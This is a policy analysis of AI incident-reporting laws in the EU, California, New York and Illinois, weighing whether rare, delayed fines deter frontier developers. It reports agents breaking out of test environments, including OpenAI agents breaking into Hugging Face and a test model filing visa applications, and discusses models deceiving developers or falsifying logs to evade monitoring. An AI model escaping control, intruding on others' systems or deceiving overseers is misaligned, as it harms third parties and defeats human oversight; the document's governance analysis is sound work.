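# Whether rare serious-incident reporting and sanctions change AI developer behaviour in time

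## How is an incident supposed to change what a developer does?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the law usually identifies them by the computing power they use in training. The European Union and several American states now require these companies to report grave failures of their models to a public authority, and allow fines for not reporting. The EU's AI Act calls a reportable failure a "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms that define it: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois instead use the term "critical safety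 incident", with a somewhat different list. Here, "serious incident" covers both.

Rules of this sort make up an incident-based regime, in which a failure triggers the duty or the penalty. The alternative is a process duty, which governs how a company tests, monitors or audits its models. A company can be penalised for breaching a process duty even in a year when none of its models did any damage.

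*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 records on serious-incident reporting, and 78 of them confirm that there is no reporting rule. The other 27 describe some required or recommended duty to report. Of the 44 UK provisions in the survey's four areas of AI governance, two concern incident reporting.

### From a decision to a change in practice

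Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model can break into computers, and decides to use an environment with weak isolation from the internet. The model gets out and enters another company's servers. Somebody notices, and the developer reports the failure to the authority. Officials there open an investigation, usually with a request for information (a formal demand for documents or answers). Eventually a regulator or a court imposes a sanction, and the developer runs its next test differently. Officials can sometimes act sooner with a stop order, which suspends an activity or withdraws a product before anyone has decided on a fine.

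Cases drop out at every link, and the losses multiply. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities: the chance that the police catch the offender, the chance of conviction once they have, and so on. The same arithmetic applies here, with one more factor at the front, because most careless tests end without any failure:

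P(sanction | careless decision) = P(failure | careless decision) × P(detection | failure) × P(report | detection) × P(investigation | report) × P(sanction | investigation)

To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the last four stages goes ahead 80% of the time, a failure leads to a sanction about 41% of the time. If one careless test in twenty produces a failure, the chance that a careless test leads to a sanction is about 2%. A process duty removes the one-in-twenty factor, because weak isolation is then a breach whether or not the model gets out. The formula is a simplification, since an outsider may find the failure and report it directly to the authorities, but it shows why a regime can look strict at each stage and still give the person who makes the original decision little reason to fear a sanction.

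Some real cases go unreported because they never meet the legal definition. A near miss is a failure that could have caused grave harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU definition leaves out near misses because it rests mainly on harm that has occurred. California's law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It does cover one kind of event before any harm occurs: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

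Other cases escape detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The monitors missed those incidents, and nobody can count the ones that people missed too. Evidence can also be lost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that many developers and the companies that deploy their models do not keep interaction logs for long, because storage is expensive or privacy policies forbid it. An investigator who arrives after the logs are gone may be able to establish little more than that something went wrong.

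Reporting deadlines are short, at most fifteen days in the EU rules and the California law that Sidhu and colleagues compare, but longer delays occur before and after the report. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a series of cases in 2026 in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of their developers' control. The companies often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's own account, as reported in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later.

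Sanction lag is the time from the conduct that caused a failure to the penalty for it. In the Hugging Face case, this lag is still growing. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and California's attorney general sued on 16 November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office subpoenaed the company in October, and no court has yet ruled on anything, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The sanction stage therefore did not properly begin until about four months after the announcement.

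### Penalties for three different things

People who talk about "fines for AI incidents" may have any of three penalties in mind.

A developer may face penalties for causing the incident. The California suit is largely of this type. The state is challenging how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about that testing, under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it can prove, IBTimes UK reports.

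A developer may instead be fined for failing to report. The model for this is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that it sets a 72-hour deadline, names the authority that must receive the notice and attaches fines to a failure to notify. If this were the only penalty, a developer could be fined heavily for reporting a small failure a week late, but would owe nothing for enormous damage its model caused if it reported that damage on time.

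A developer may also be fined for breaching a process duty. American legislators are debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters. If such a duty carried a fine, a company that skipped the audit would be liable even if its model never caused an incident.

The difference matters most to a developer that has just discovered a breakout that no outsider has noticed. Reporting it exposes the developer to the penalty for causing the incident, and perhaps to private lawsuits, while silence is penalised only if someone finds out. So a heavy penalty for the incident can discourage reporting, unless the fine for silence is large and discovery is likely. Process penalties reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because a candid report may reveal that the developer skipped a test.

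### Deterrence and learning

One way a regime can change conduct is through deterrence, in which the developer takes more care because it fears the penalty. Criminologists describe a penalty by its certainty (how likely it is), celerity (how soon it follows the conduct) and severity (how large it is). They also distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the one who suffers it, from general deterrence, its effect on everyone else who sees or expects it. General deterrence can operate before anyone has been penalised.

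Tyler, in a review for NSI (2024), ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed (celerity) and then its severity. Nagin argues that the certainty of getting caught accounts for most of the deterrent effect, whatever punishment follows. He says speed has been studied so little because it is hard to measure and because, for most punishments, theory does not predict whether acting faster deters more or less. A person may sensibly want to get a prison term over with, for example. Fines are an exception, since a person is always better off paying them later, and they are the standard penalty in the AI reporting laws. However, Nagin's evidence comes from individuals and street crime, so it should be applied to companies only with caution.

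One of his explanations for why certainty deters does seem to apply to AI developers. An arrest can damage a person's social and economic standing and their reputation with friends and family, whatever the court later decides. Similarly, a developer that has to admit publicly that it lost control of a model may lose customers or face awkward questions from investors long before any fine. If so, disclosure is itself a quick sanction, but it loses most of that force when the report goes to an authority in confidence.

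The other route is learning, where someone uses the contents of the report to fix the fault. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeat failures as one of the main uses of such reports. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, expect a reporting system to enable continuous learning, narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and give regulators and industry the chance to coordinate their response.

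Who learns from an incident depends on where the report goes. The developer can learn from its own failure without a law, although a duty to explain the cause in writing may force it to investigate more carefully. Its rivals learn only if the information is shared. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. Governments may learn that an existing rule has a gap. In each case somebody has to work out the cause and act on it, because, as Sidhu and colleagues state explicitly, collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk.

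Developers can learn from an incident without waiting for a sanction, so learning could change their behaviour much faster. But it requires candour, which the threat of punishment discourages. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reviews eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that he founded. He had hoped that companies would contribute their own cases, but they mostly have not. In his view, an honest internal account of what went wrong is just what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find, so the companies best placed to understand failures are the most reluctant to write them down. He favours blameless reporting modelled on aviation, where the aim is to learn from the first occurrence of a failure rather than punish it. The American aviation system that Bommasani and colleagues describe is similar, with NASA collecting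 confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator.

Blamelessness is probably not enough, however, because some fixes are expensive. A developer may know exactly why its test environment leaked and still not want to lose a month of training while its engineers rebuild the environment.

### How soon is "in time"?

A consequence comes in time if it reaches the developer before a worse failure and before the developer's next decision of the same kind, such as the next training run or release. Nobody can predict when the worse failure will happen, but the next decision is easier to date because model releases are public.

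Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. In 2026 it found that the top model on this index had changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4, the leader before that, had led for 352 days. A model takes the lead with any gain, even one within the margin of error, and Epoch AI accepts that several of the periods would be moderately longer under a stricter test. The count also treats models from the same company separately, so it includes OpenAI's o1 overtaking OpenAI's o1-mini in December 2024.

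That last weakness hardly matters to a regulator who wants to influence a particular developer, since a company that overtakes its own earlier model has still made a new decision to release. The release dates in Epoch AI's data show how often developers make that decision. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by 23 April 2026, an average of one about every nine weeks. Anthropic released four models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, at almost the same interval. Training runs and internal tests are probably more frequent still, and the Hugging Face break-in came out of a test rather than a release.

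A fifteen-day reporting deadline is quick enough when releases are nine weeks apart. The California lawsuit came about seventeen weeks after OpenAI's announcement, or nearly two releases later at that pace, and a judgment will take longer. A fine that comes after ten more releases might still improve the eleventh, but the ten will already have happened, each likely with a more capable model than the one before.

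### The case for a rare penalty, and the case against

Defenders of an incident-based regime can answer that a penalty can change behaviour before it is ever imposed. The few frontier developers employ good lawyers, and all of them will study the first large judgment against any one of them. Unlike most street criminals, they also plan and budget. If a company's directors believe that a catastrophic failure could ruin the business, they have reason to pay for proper isolation before the first test, and the sanction lag then makes little difference. On this view, a single grave penalty, or even a credible threat of one, could discipline the whole industry in advance, and long periods without an incident would be the expected result.

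Sceptics reply that developers have little reason to expect a penalty. There is no settled record of such penalties against frontier developers yet, and so many steps separate an incident from a penalty that any one careless decision will probably go unpunished. The reward for speed is certain and immediate, because a company that stops to rebuild its test environment may see a rival take the lead within weeks. By the time a court rules on one failure, the developer will have trained and released several more models using the same practices that caused it. If the first failure serious enough to trigger the regime is also the worst, the penalty will come too late to prevent it.

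## What must AI developers report, how fast, and what can it cost them?

The new laws would mainly fine developers for hiding an incident or breaking a published promise, rather than for grave damage done by their models. Defenders and sceptics of rare penalties often argue as if the damage itself would be fined. Many alarming failures also fall outside the laws' definitions.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after legislators accepted what was essentially a rewrite based on California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The New York State Senate has published the amended text. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor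 signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The deadlines come from a Code of Practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. The American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so its rules reach somewhat smaller models too.

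| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the penalty is for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | Failing to report; failing to publish or send required documents; misleading statements; breaking the company's own safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
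| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour report as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition | 72 hours from having facts to believe that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; 24-hour report as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as California, plus failing to obtain an independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
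| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of the duties on general-purpose models, including reporting; obstructing the Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

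### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words, and the definition has four categories.

One kind of reportable incident concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model. An incident occurs if someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would have nothing to report under this heading. The whistleblower part of the same California act uses a wider definition that also counts damage to property. That definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but the company's duty to report follows the narrower one.

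Another category is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises. The acts define such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

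It is unclear whether the harm has to reach these thresholds to be reportable. On the natural reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties has materialised only when there are more than 50 casualties. But a lawyer could argue that ten injuries from a failed biological attack are still harm from the same risk. Under both readings, some harm must occur before the developer has to report.

Loss of control of a model counts as an incident if it causes even one death or bodily injury. If an agent escapes its developer's control and wipes a hospital's records, this counts under the same heading only if a patient is physically harmed as a result. None of the three acts defines "loss of control".

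The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It is the only one of the four that requires no actual harm, but it is narrow. Misleading a customer doesn't count, and neither does leaving a badly isolated test environment without deceiving anybody, which matters for the breakouts of 2026. The developer is also the first to judge whether the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it has a strong interest in concluding that it doesn't.

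Even the 24-hour rule requires that an incident has already occurred. It applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it helps when harm has begun and may spread, or when a deceptive model is still running. A developer that only foresees a disaster may have no duty under these acts to warn anyone.

### The European definition beside the American one

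The EU definition covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms Sidhu and colleagues list. It is wider in most respects. One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough, however the model contributed, and property damage must be serious but can be far below a billion dollars.

Suppose an agent acting on its own does $200 million of damage to a manufacturer's plant and nobody is hurt. On the natural reading of the American definition, the damage is too small to be a catastrophe, and it is not a loss-of-control incident because there is no bodily injury. In Europe it would probably be serious harm to property, and reportable. Now suppose a model falsifies its own logs during training to get around its monitors, and engineers catch it before anything else happens. The American laws may well require a report, but the EU definition does not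 because no harm has followed.

The Code of Practice goes a little beyond the Act's list. It gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out. A signatory would therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft even if nobody had been injured, while an American state would hear of it only after an injury.

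### When the clock starts, and what arrives

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline one of the "marked departures" from California's law. When the clock starts may matter as much as how long it runs. California's fifteen days run from the discovery of the incident, and a developer could investigate for some time before accepting that it has discovered one. In Illinois, the clock starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's 72 hours run from a "determination" or from the point at which the developer meets the same test as in Illinois. Because the two are joined by "or", a developer might argue that it can wait for the later date.

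Even the strictest of these reporting deadlines starts only when the developer notices something, so none of them would have shortened the time before Hugging Face told OpenAI about the break-in.

An American report can be very brief. The forms ask for the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't ask for the cause or the remedy. A developer that finds out more later may amend its report but does not have to. In the EU, the Act also requires information about possible corrective measures, and the Code adds a root cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If reports are meant to help the industry learn, this difference in content probably matters more than the difference between a three-day and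 a fifteen-day deadline.

Rivals and the public will see little of the American reports. All three states exempt them from public-records laws, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. Instead, the agencies that receive them must produce anonymised, aggregated annual summaries of incidents, starting on 1 January of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, it is hard to see how a summary could be anonymous and still give enough detail for another developer to know what to fix. A company releasing a model every nine weeks would also have released five or six more if it had to wait a year for the summary.

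China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. Measures from 2023 require providers of generative AI who find illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Neither set of rules was written with loss of control of a frontier model in mind.

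### What the fines punish

A company can face a civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety practices, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", the published document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. New York has the same four grounds, and Illinois adds failure to obtain an audit.

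Causing an incident is not among the listed grounds for a penalty. A model might give expert help to someone who releases a pathogen and kills sixty people. The developer would owe nothing under SB 53 if it reported this within a day, had been truthful about the risks and had followed its framework. It might still owe a great deal under other laws, because the state acts leave existing duties and remedies in place. California is relying on such laws in its suit against OpenAI.

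Every frontier developer must report its incidents, but in all three states only "large" developers can face these civil penalties if they don't. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The framework ground comes closest to penalising careless work because it works as a duty to follow a process. A framework must cover, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its unreleased model weights and manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. A company that promises to isolate its models during cyber tests and then does not has broken its framework.

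The weakness of holding a company to its own framework is that the company decides what to promise. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, and a vague description is hard to breach. The company may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and its justification within 30 days. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" these matters, which may help. Even so, a cautious lawyer would advise a client to promise less. Publicity works against this, because customers and journalists can read the framework and notice if the company weakens it.

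The penalties are modest. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the rewrite cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even for the smallest company that can be liable, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The acts tie the amount to the severity of the violation but do not specify how to count violations, so one late report may well count as one violation.

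These penalties apply only if the attorney general brings a civil action and wins it. The fastest penalty in the American laws is a civil penalty of $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois, which the responsible agency can levy after notice and a hearing. It applies to a large developer that operates a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, or that does not correct false information in that statement.

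Article 101 of the EU Act goes further, letting the Commission fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching any of the duties on general-purpose models. For the most capable models, these include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and keeping the model secure. If a serious incident revealed that a developer's safeguards had been negligently weak, the Commission could fine it for them even if it had reported the incident on time. The fine would not be for the harm itself, but the developer would still have reason to fear the causes of the failure becoming known.

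Penalties can discourage candour in these reports. A report filed on time cannot by itself lead to a fine under the American acts, but it may show that the company ignored its framework, and none of the three acts gives a developer immunity for what it reveals. In Illinois, the developer must send the report to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue it for a penalty. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. A developer's lawyers will notice this, and the "short and plain statement" gives them plenty of room to leave out useful detail.

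### What the legislators wanted

The penalties look less odd given the laws' stated aims. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators write that timely reporting keeps the authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and allows the government to monitor, assess and respond. They say that they intend to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. They do not mention penalties. New York's findings are very similar, but the only benefit of reporting they give is that the government can "monitor effectively". In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor of the Illinois law spoke of "setting clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety" and of a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks.

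*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for reading SB 53 this way. It argues that AI changes so quickly that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, and may leave society exposed if they act late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The report is a good guide to the thinking behind the law because its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California policy report that first outlined the approach. It is not disinterested, though, since another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

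If the purpose of SB 53 is to keep information flowing, it would be a mistake to judge the law only as a deterrent. Fines for failing to report and for making false statements are then the right ones, because they protect that flow.

But the law should then be judged by the evidence it produces, and its definition of an incident leaves out nearly all near misses, which could supply most of the evidence about how models fail. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. More evidence will probably come from the parts of SB 53 that don't depend on an incident. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. These reports roughly keep pace with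 the industry.

Using incident reports as evidence for later policy also adds a delay, because the evidence changes a developer's behaviour only after somebody has made the policy. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of which models and companies count as "frontier", but this duty does not cover the definition of an incident. New York's law is more flexible, since its new office can recommend changes to the law and may consider regulations requiring further information after an incident.

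### The federal demand for disclosure

The federal government has so far relied on urging AI companies to report incidents. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications on the State Department's website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, told AI companies that they must report security incidents immediately and repair the damage. Its statement called notification and repair a critical national security duty and warned that late reports would not be tolerated, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI*. As reported, the demand is much broader than the state laws because it applies even when nobody is injured and allows no grace period. However, it states no sanction or means of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to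 report incidents*, which relays accounts by Anadolu Agency and Axios.

It is doubtful that the statement created a legal duty. On 17 October, Clayton still said only that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was firmer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Legislators are also debating the bill on independent security audits, which would be legally binding if it passed.

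By November the task force had changed its approach. At a White House meeting, its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones. The officials thought the agencies' existing criteria for acting against companies might be out of date and might discourage them from sharing important information. This account comes from a single unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. If the agencies follow the recommendation, developers deciding how much to disclose will have to weigh federal leniency against the risk of state action such as California's court case against OpenAI. The task force's recommendations to the president are due by about 1 February 2027, a month after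 the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

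## How large must a penalty be if it is rare and late?

Whether a fine of $1 million is too small depends on what it has to outweigh, which for a developer is usually the cost of working more carefully. The standard way to compare the two comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of an essay from 1968 that treats offenders as people making an ordinary economic choice. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than anything else they could do with their time and money. If p is the chance of conviction, f the cost of the punishment in money and Y the gain from the offence, the expected utility of offending is

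p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the person values a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to Y − pf, so the offence pays when the gain is larger than pf, the expected punishment.

### The condition for a developer

A developer that skips a precaution saves what the precaution would have cost. It faces a penalty only if its model then causes an incident, so Becker's p is the product of the chance of an incident and the chance of a sanction afterwards. His formula has no term for delay and needs a discount factor, because a company gives less weight to a fine due in two years than to the same fine due today.

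Let the yearly chance of an incident be a with the precaution and a + q without it. A developer that takes the precaution expects to lose c + a × s × F / (1 + r)^T. One that skips it expects to lose (a + q) × s × F / (1 + r)^T. The terms in a cancel, and the precaution is the cheaper choice if

c < q × s × F / (1 + r)^T

The terms mean the following:

- c is the yearly cost of the precaution, including the cost of any delay to the developer's other work.
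- q is the rise in the yearly chance of an incident if the developer skips the precaution.
- s is the chance that an incident leads to a sanction. It covers every step from detection to the final penalty.
- F is the penalty.
- T is the sanction lag in years.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the developer demands for giving up money now. At a rate of 20%, $120 due in a year weighs the same as $100 today.

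Suppose that proper isolation of test environments costs $50 million a year, that going without it raises the yearly chance of a serious incident by 0.10, and that half of all incidents lead to a sanction. Going without isolation then raises the yearly chance of a sanction by 0.05 (q × s). An immediate penalty would have to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.05, or $1.0 billion, to make isolation the cheaper choice, and a later penalty would have to be larger.

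| Sanction lag | Penalty needed at r = 20% | Penalty needed at r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Two years | $1.44 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Five years | $2.49 billion | $7.59 billion |

Rarity therefore multiplies the necessary penalty by 20, while a two-year delay multiplies it by another 1.4 to 2.3. Delay would need to last more than seven years to match the effect of rarity at a 50% annual discount rate, and more than sixteen years at 20%. On this arithmetic, if the only aim is to make developers give the fine more weight, a regulator with limited staff would do better to catch more cases than to finish the same cases sooner. Speed has other benefits, because a developer may repeat the careless practice while it waits for a decision.

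Most of the factor of 20 arises because incidents are rare, not because the regime is faulty. If an incident happens once in ten years and does $500 million of harm, the precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and is only just worth its cost. A certain and immediate penalty of $500 million, equal to the harm, would then be enough. Becker points out that a punishment can fit the crime only if the chance of conviction is close to one. The penalty has to exceed the harm only because some incidents go unpunished and the others are punished late. In the example, these two problems together raise it to between 2.9 and 4.5 times the harm.

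The condition also assumes that careful and careless developers pay the same penalty when an incident occurs. If only careless developers pay, the incentive to take care is stronger. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that this is because a party that takes proper care escapes liability entirely, instead of only making it less likely. Suppose that a well-isolated developer still faces a 0.05 yearly chance of an incident, and a badly isolated one 0.15. Under this rule, taking care removes the whole 0.15 from the developer's legal risk, and the penalty needed, if imposed immediately, falls from $1.0 billion to about $670 million. Fines for breaking a safety framework or for a negligent breach of the EU rules could work this way, provided that officials can tell afterwards which developers were careful.

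The necessary penalty depends on what the developer believes beforehand. If its managers put q at 0.02 when it is really 0.10, the penalty must be five times as large. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that is right, the managers knew that q was high and accepted the risk because of something else in the condition.

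### How long until somebody is punished?

The same numbers show how long the industry would wait for its first penalty. Suppose five developers all skip the precaution, and it would have removed the whole 0.10 annual risk. If half of incidents lead to a sanction, each developer has one sanctioned incident every 20 years on average, and the five together have one every four years. With a two-year lag, the first penalty arrives after about six years. By then, each developer would have made about 35 releases at the recent pace of one every nine weeks.

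Four years is only an average. If the incidents are independent, there is a 36% chance that the first four years pass without an incident that will lead to a sanction, and an 8% chance that the first ten do. Real incidents may come in clusters because developers use similar methods and hire from one another. Clustering would lengthen the quiet periods and put more incidents in the bad years.

A period without serious incidents is also weak evidence that the threat of a penalty is working. Even if all five developers are careless, there is about a 35% chance that none of them has a serious incident in two years. Legislators who reviewed the law after two years without one would therefore have little basis for deciding whether it had made anyone more careful. Developers would also struggle to estimate s, because they could not learn how often incidents lead to penalties until several incidents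 had occurred.

### What the laws allow

The maximum American penalties are far below those in the example. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 in ten and a half minutes, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a repeated violation in about half an hour.

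Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a rough, unaudited measure that projects a short period's sales over a whole year. It differs from turnover, which is what a company actually sold in a given year. News outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion in September, which would make $1 million equal to seven and a half minutes of revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to accounting. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's revenue for July to September was $10 billion, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly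 50% to US$10 billion*. On that figure, $1 million is about 13 minutes of revenue, a few minutes more than the $70 billion figure implies.

Under this condition, a $1 million penalty justifies a precaution costing at most $50,000 a year, or about $35,000 if the penalty comes two years later and the discount rate is 20%. Neither amount would pay for one security engineer. The company also faces the penalty only if the incident shows that it broke its own published framework, because SB 53 does not fine the incident itself.

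The $1 million ceiling on the fine is also low as an incentive to report. Even if a developer is certain that its silence will eventually be discovered, the fine gives it no financial reason to report if it expects reporting to cost over $1 million more than later discovery would, not counting the fine.

The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover is far higher, but it is based on the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its first public share sale gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Three per cent of the 2025 figure is about $138 million. Anthropic took in that much every 18 hours in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about $17 billion. In general, if revenue grows by a factor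 of g in a year, a cap of 3% of last year's turnover is 3%/g of this year's.

Delay can also raise the maximum fine, however, if the company is growing. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2027, the cap would depend on turnover in 2026, assuming the year before the decision is the one that counts. Anthropic brought in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the cap would be at least $1.0 billion, seven times the cap for a fine in 2026. For a company growing this quickly, waiting a year raises the cap by much more than discounting takes away, even at 50% a year. The maximum fine would then be large enough to justify the hypothetical precaution if the company paid at once, but not if it paid two years later. European fines can therefore be about the right size for the largest developers, if the Commission is willing to go near its maximum. Penalties under the American reporting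 laws are about a thousand times too small.

The total penalty in California's suit against OpenAI depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each case counts as one violation, the penalty for 80 cases would be $200,000 per defendant. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counts as a violation, the penalty for that attack alone would be about $1.75 million per defendant.

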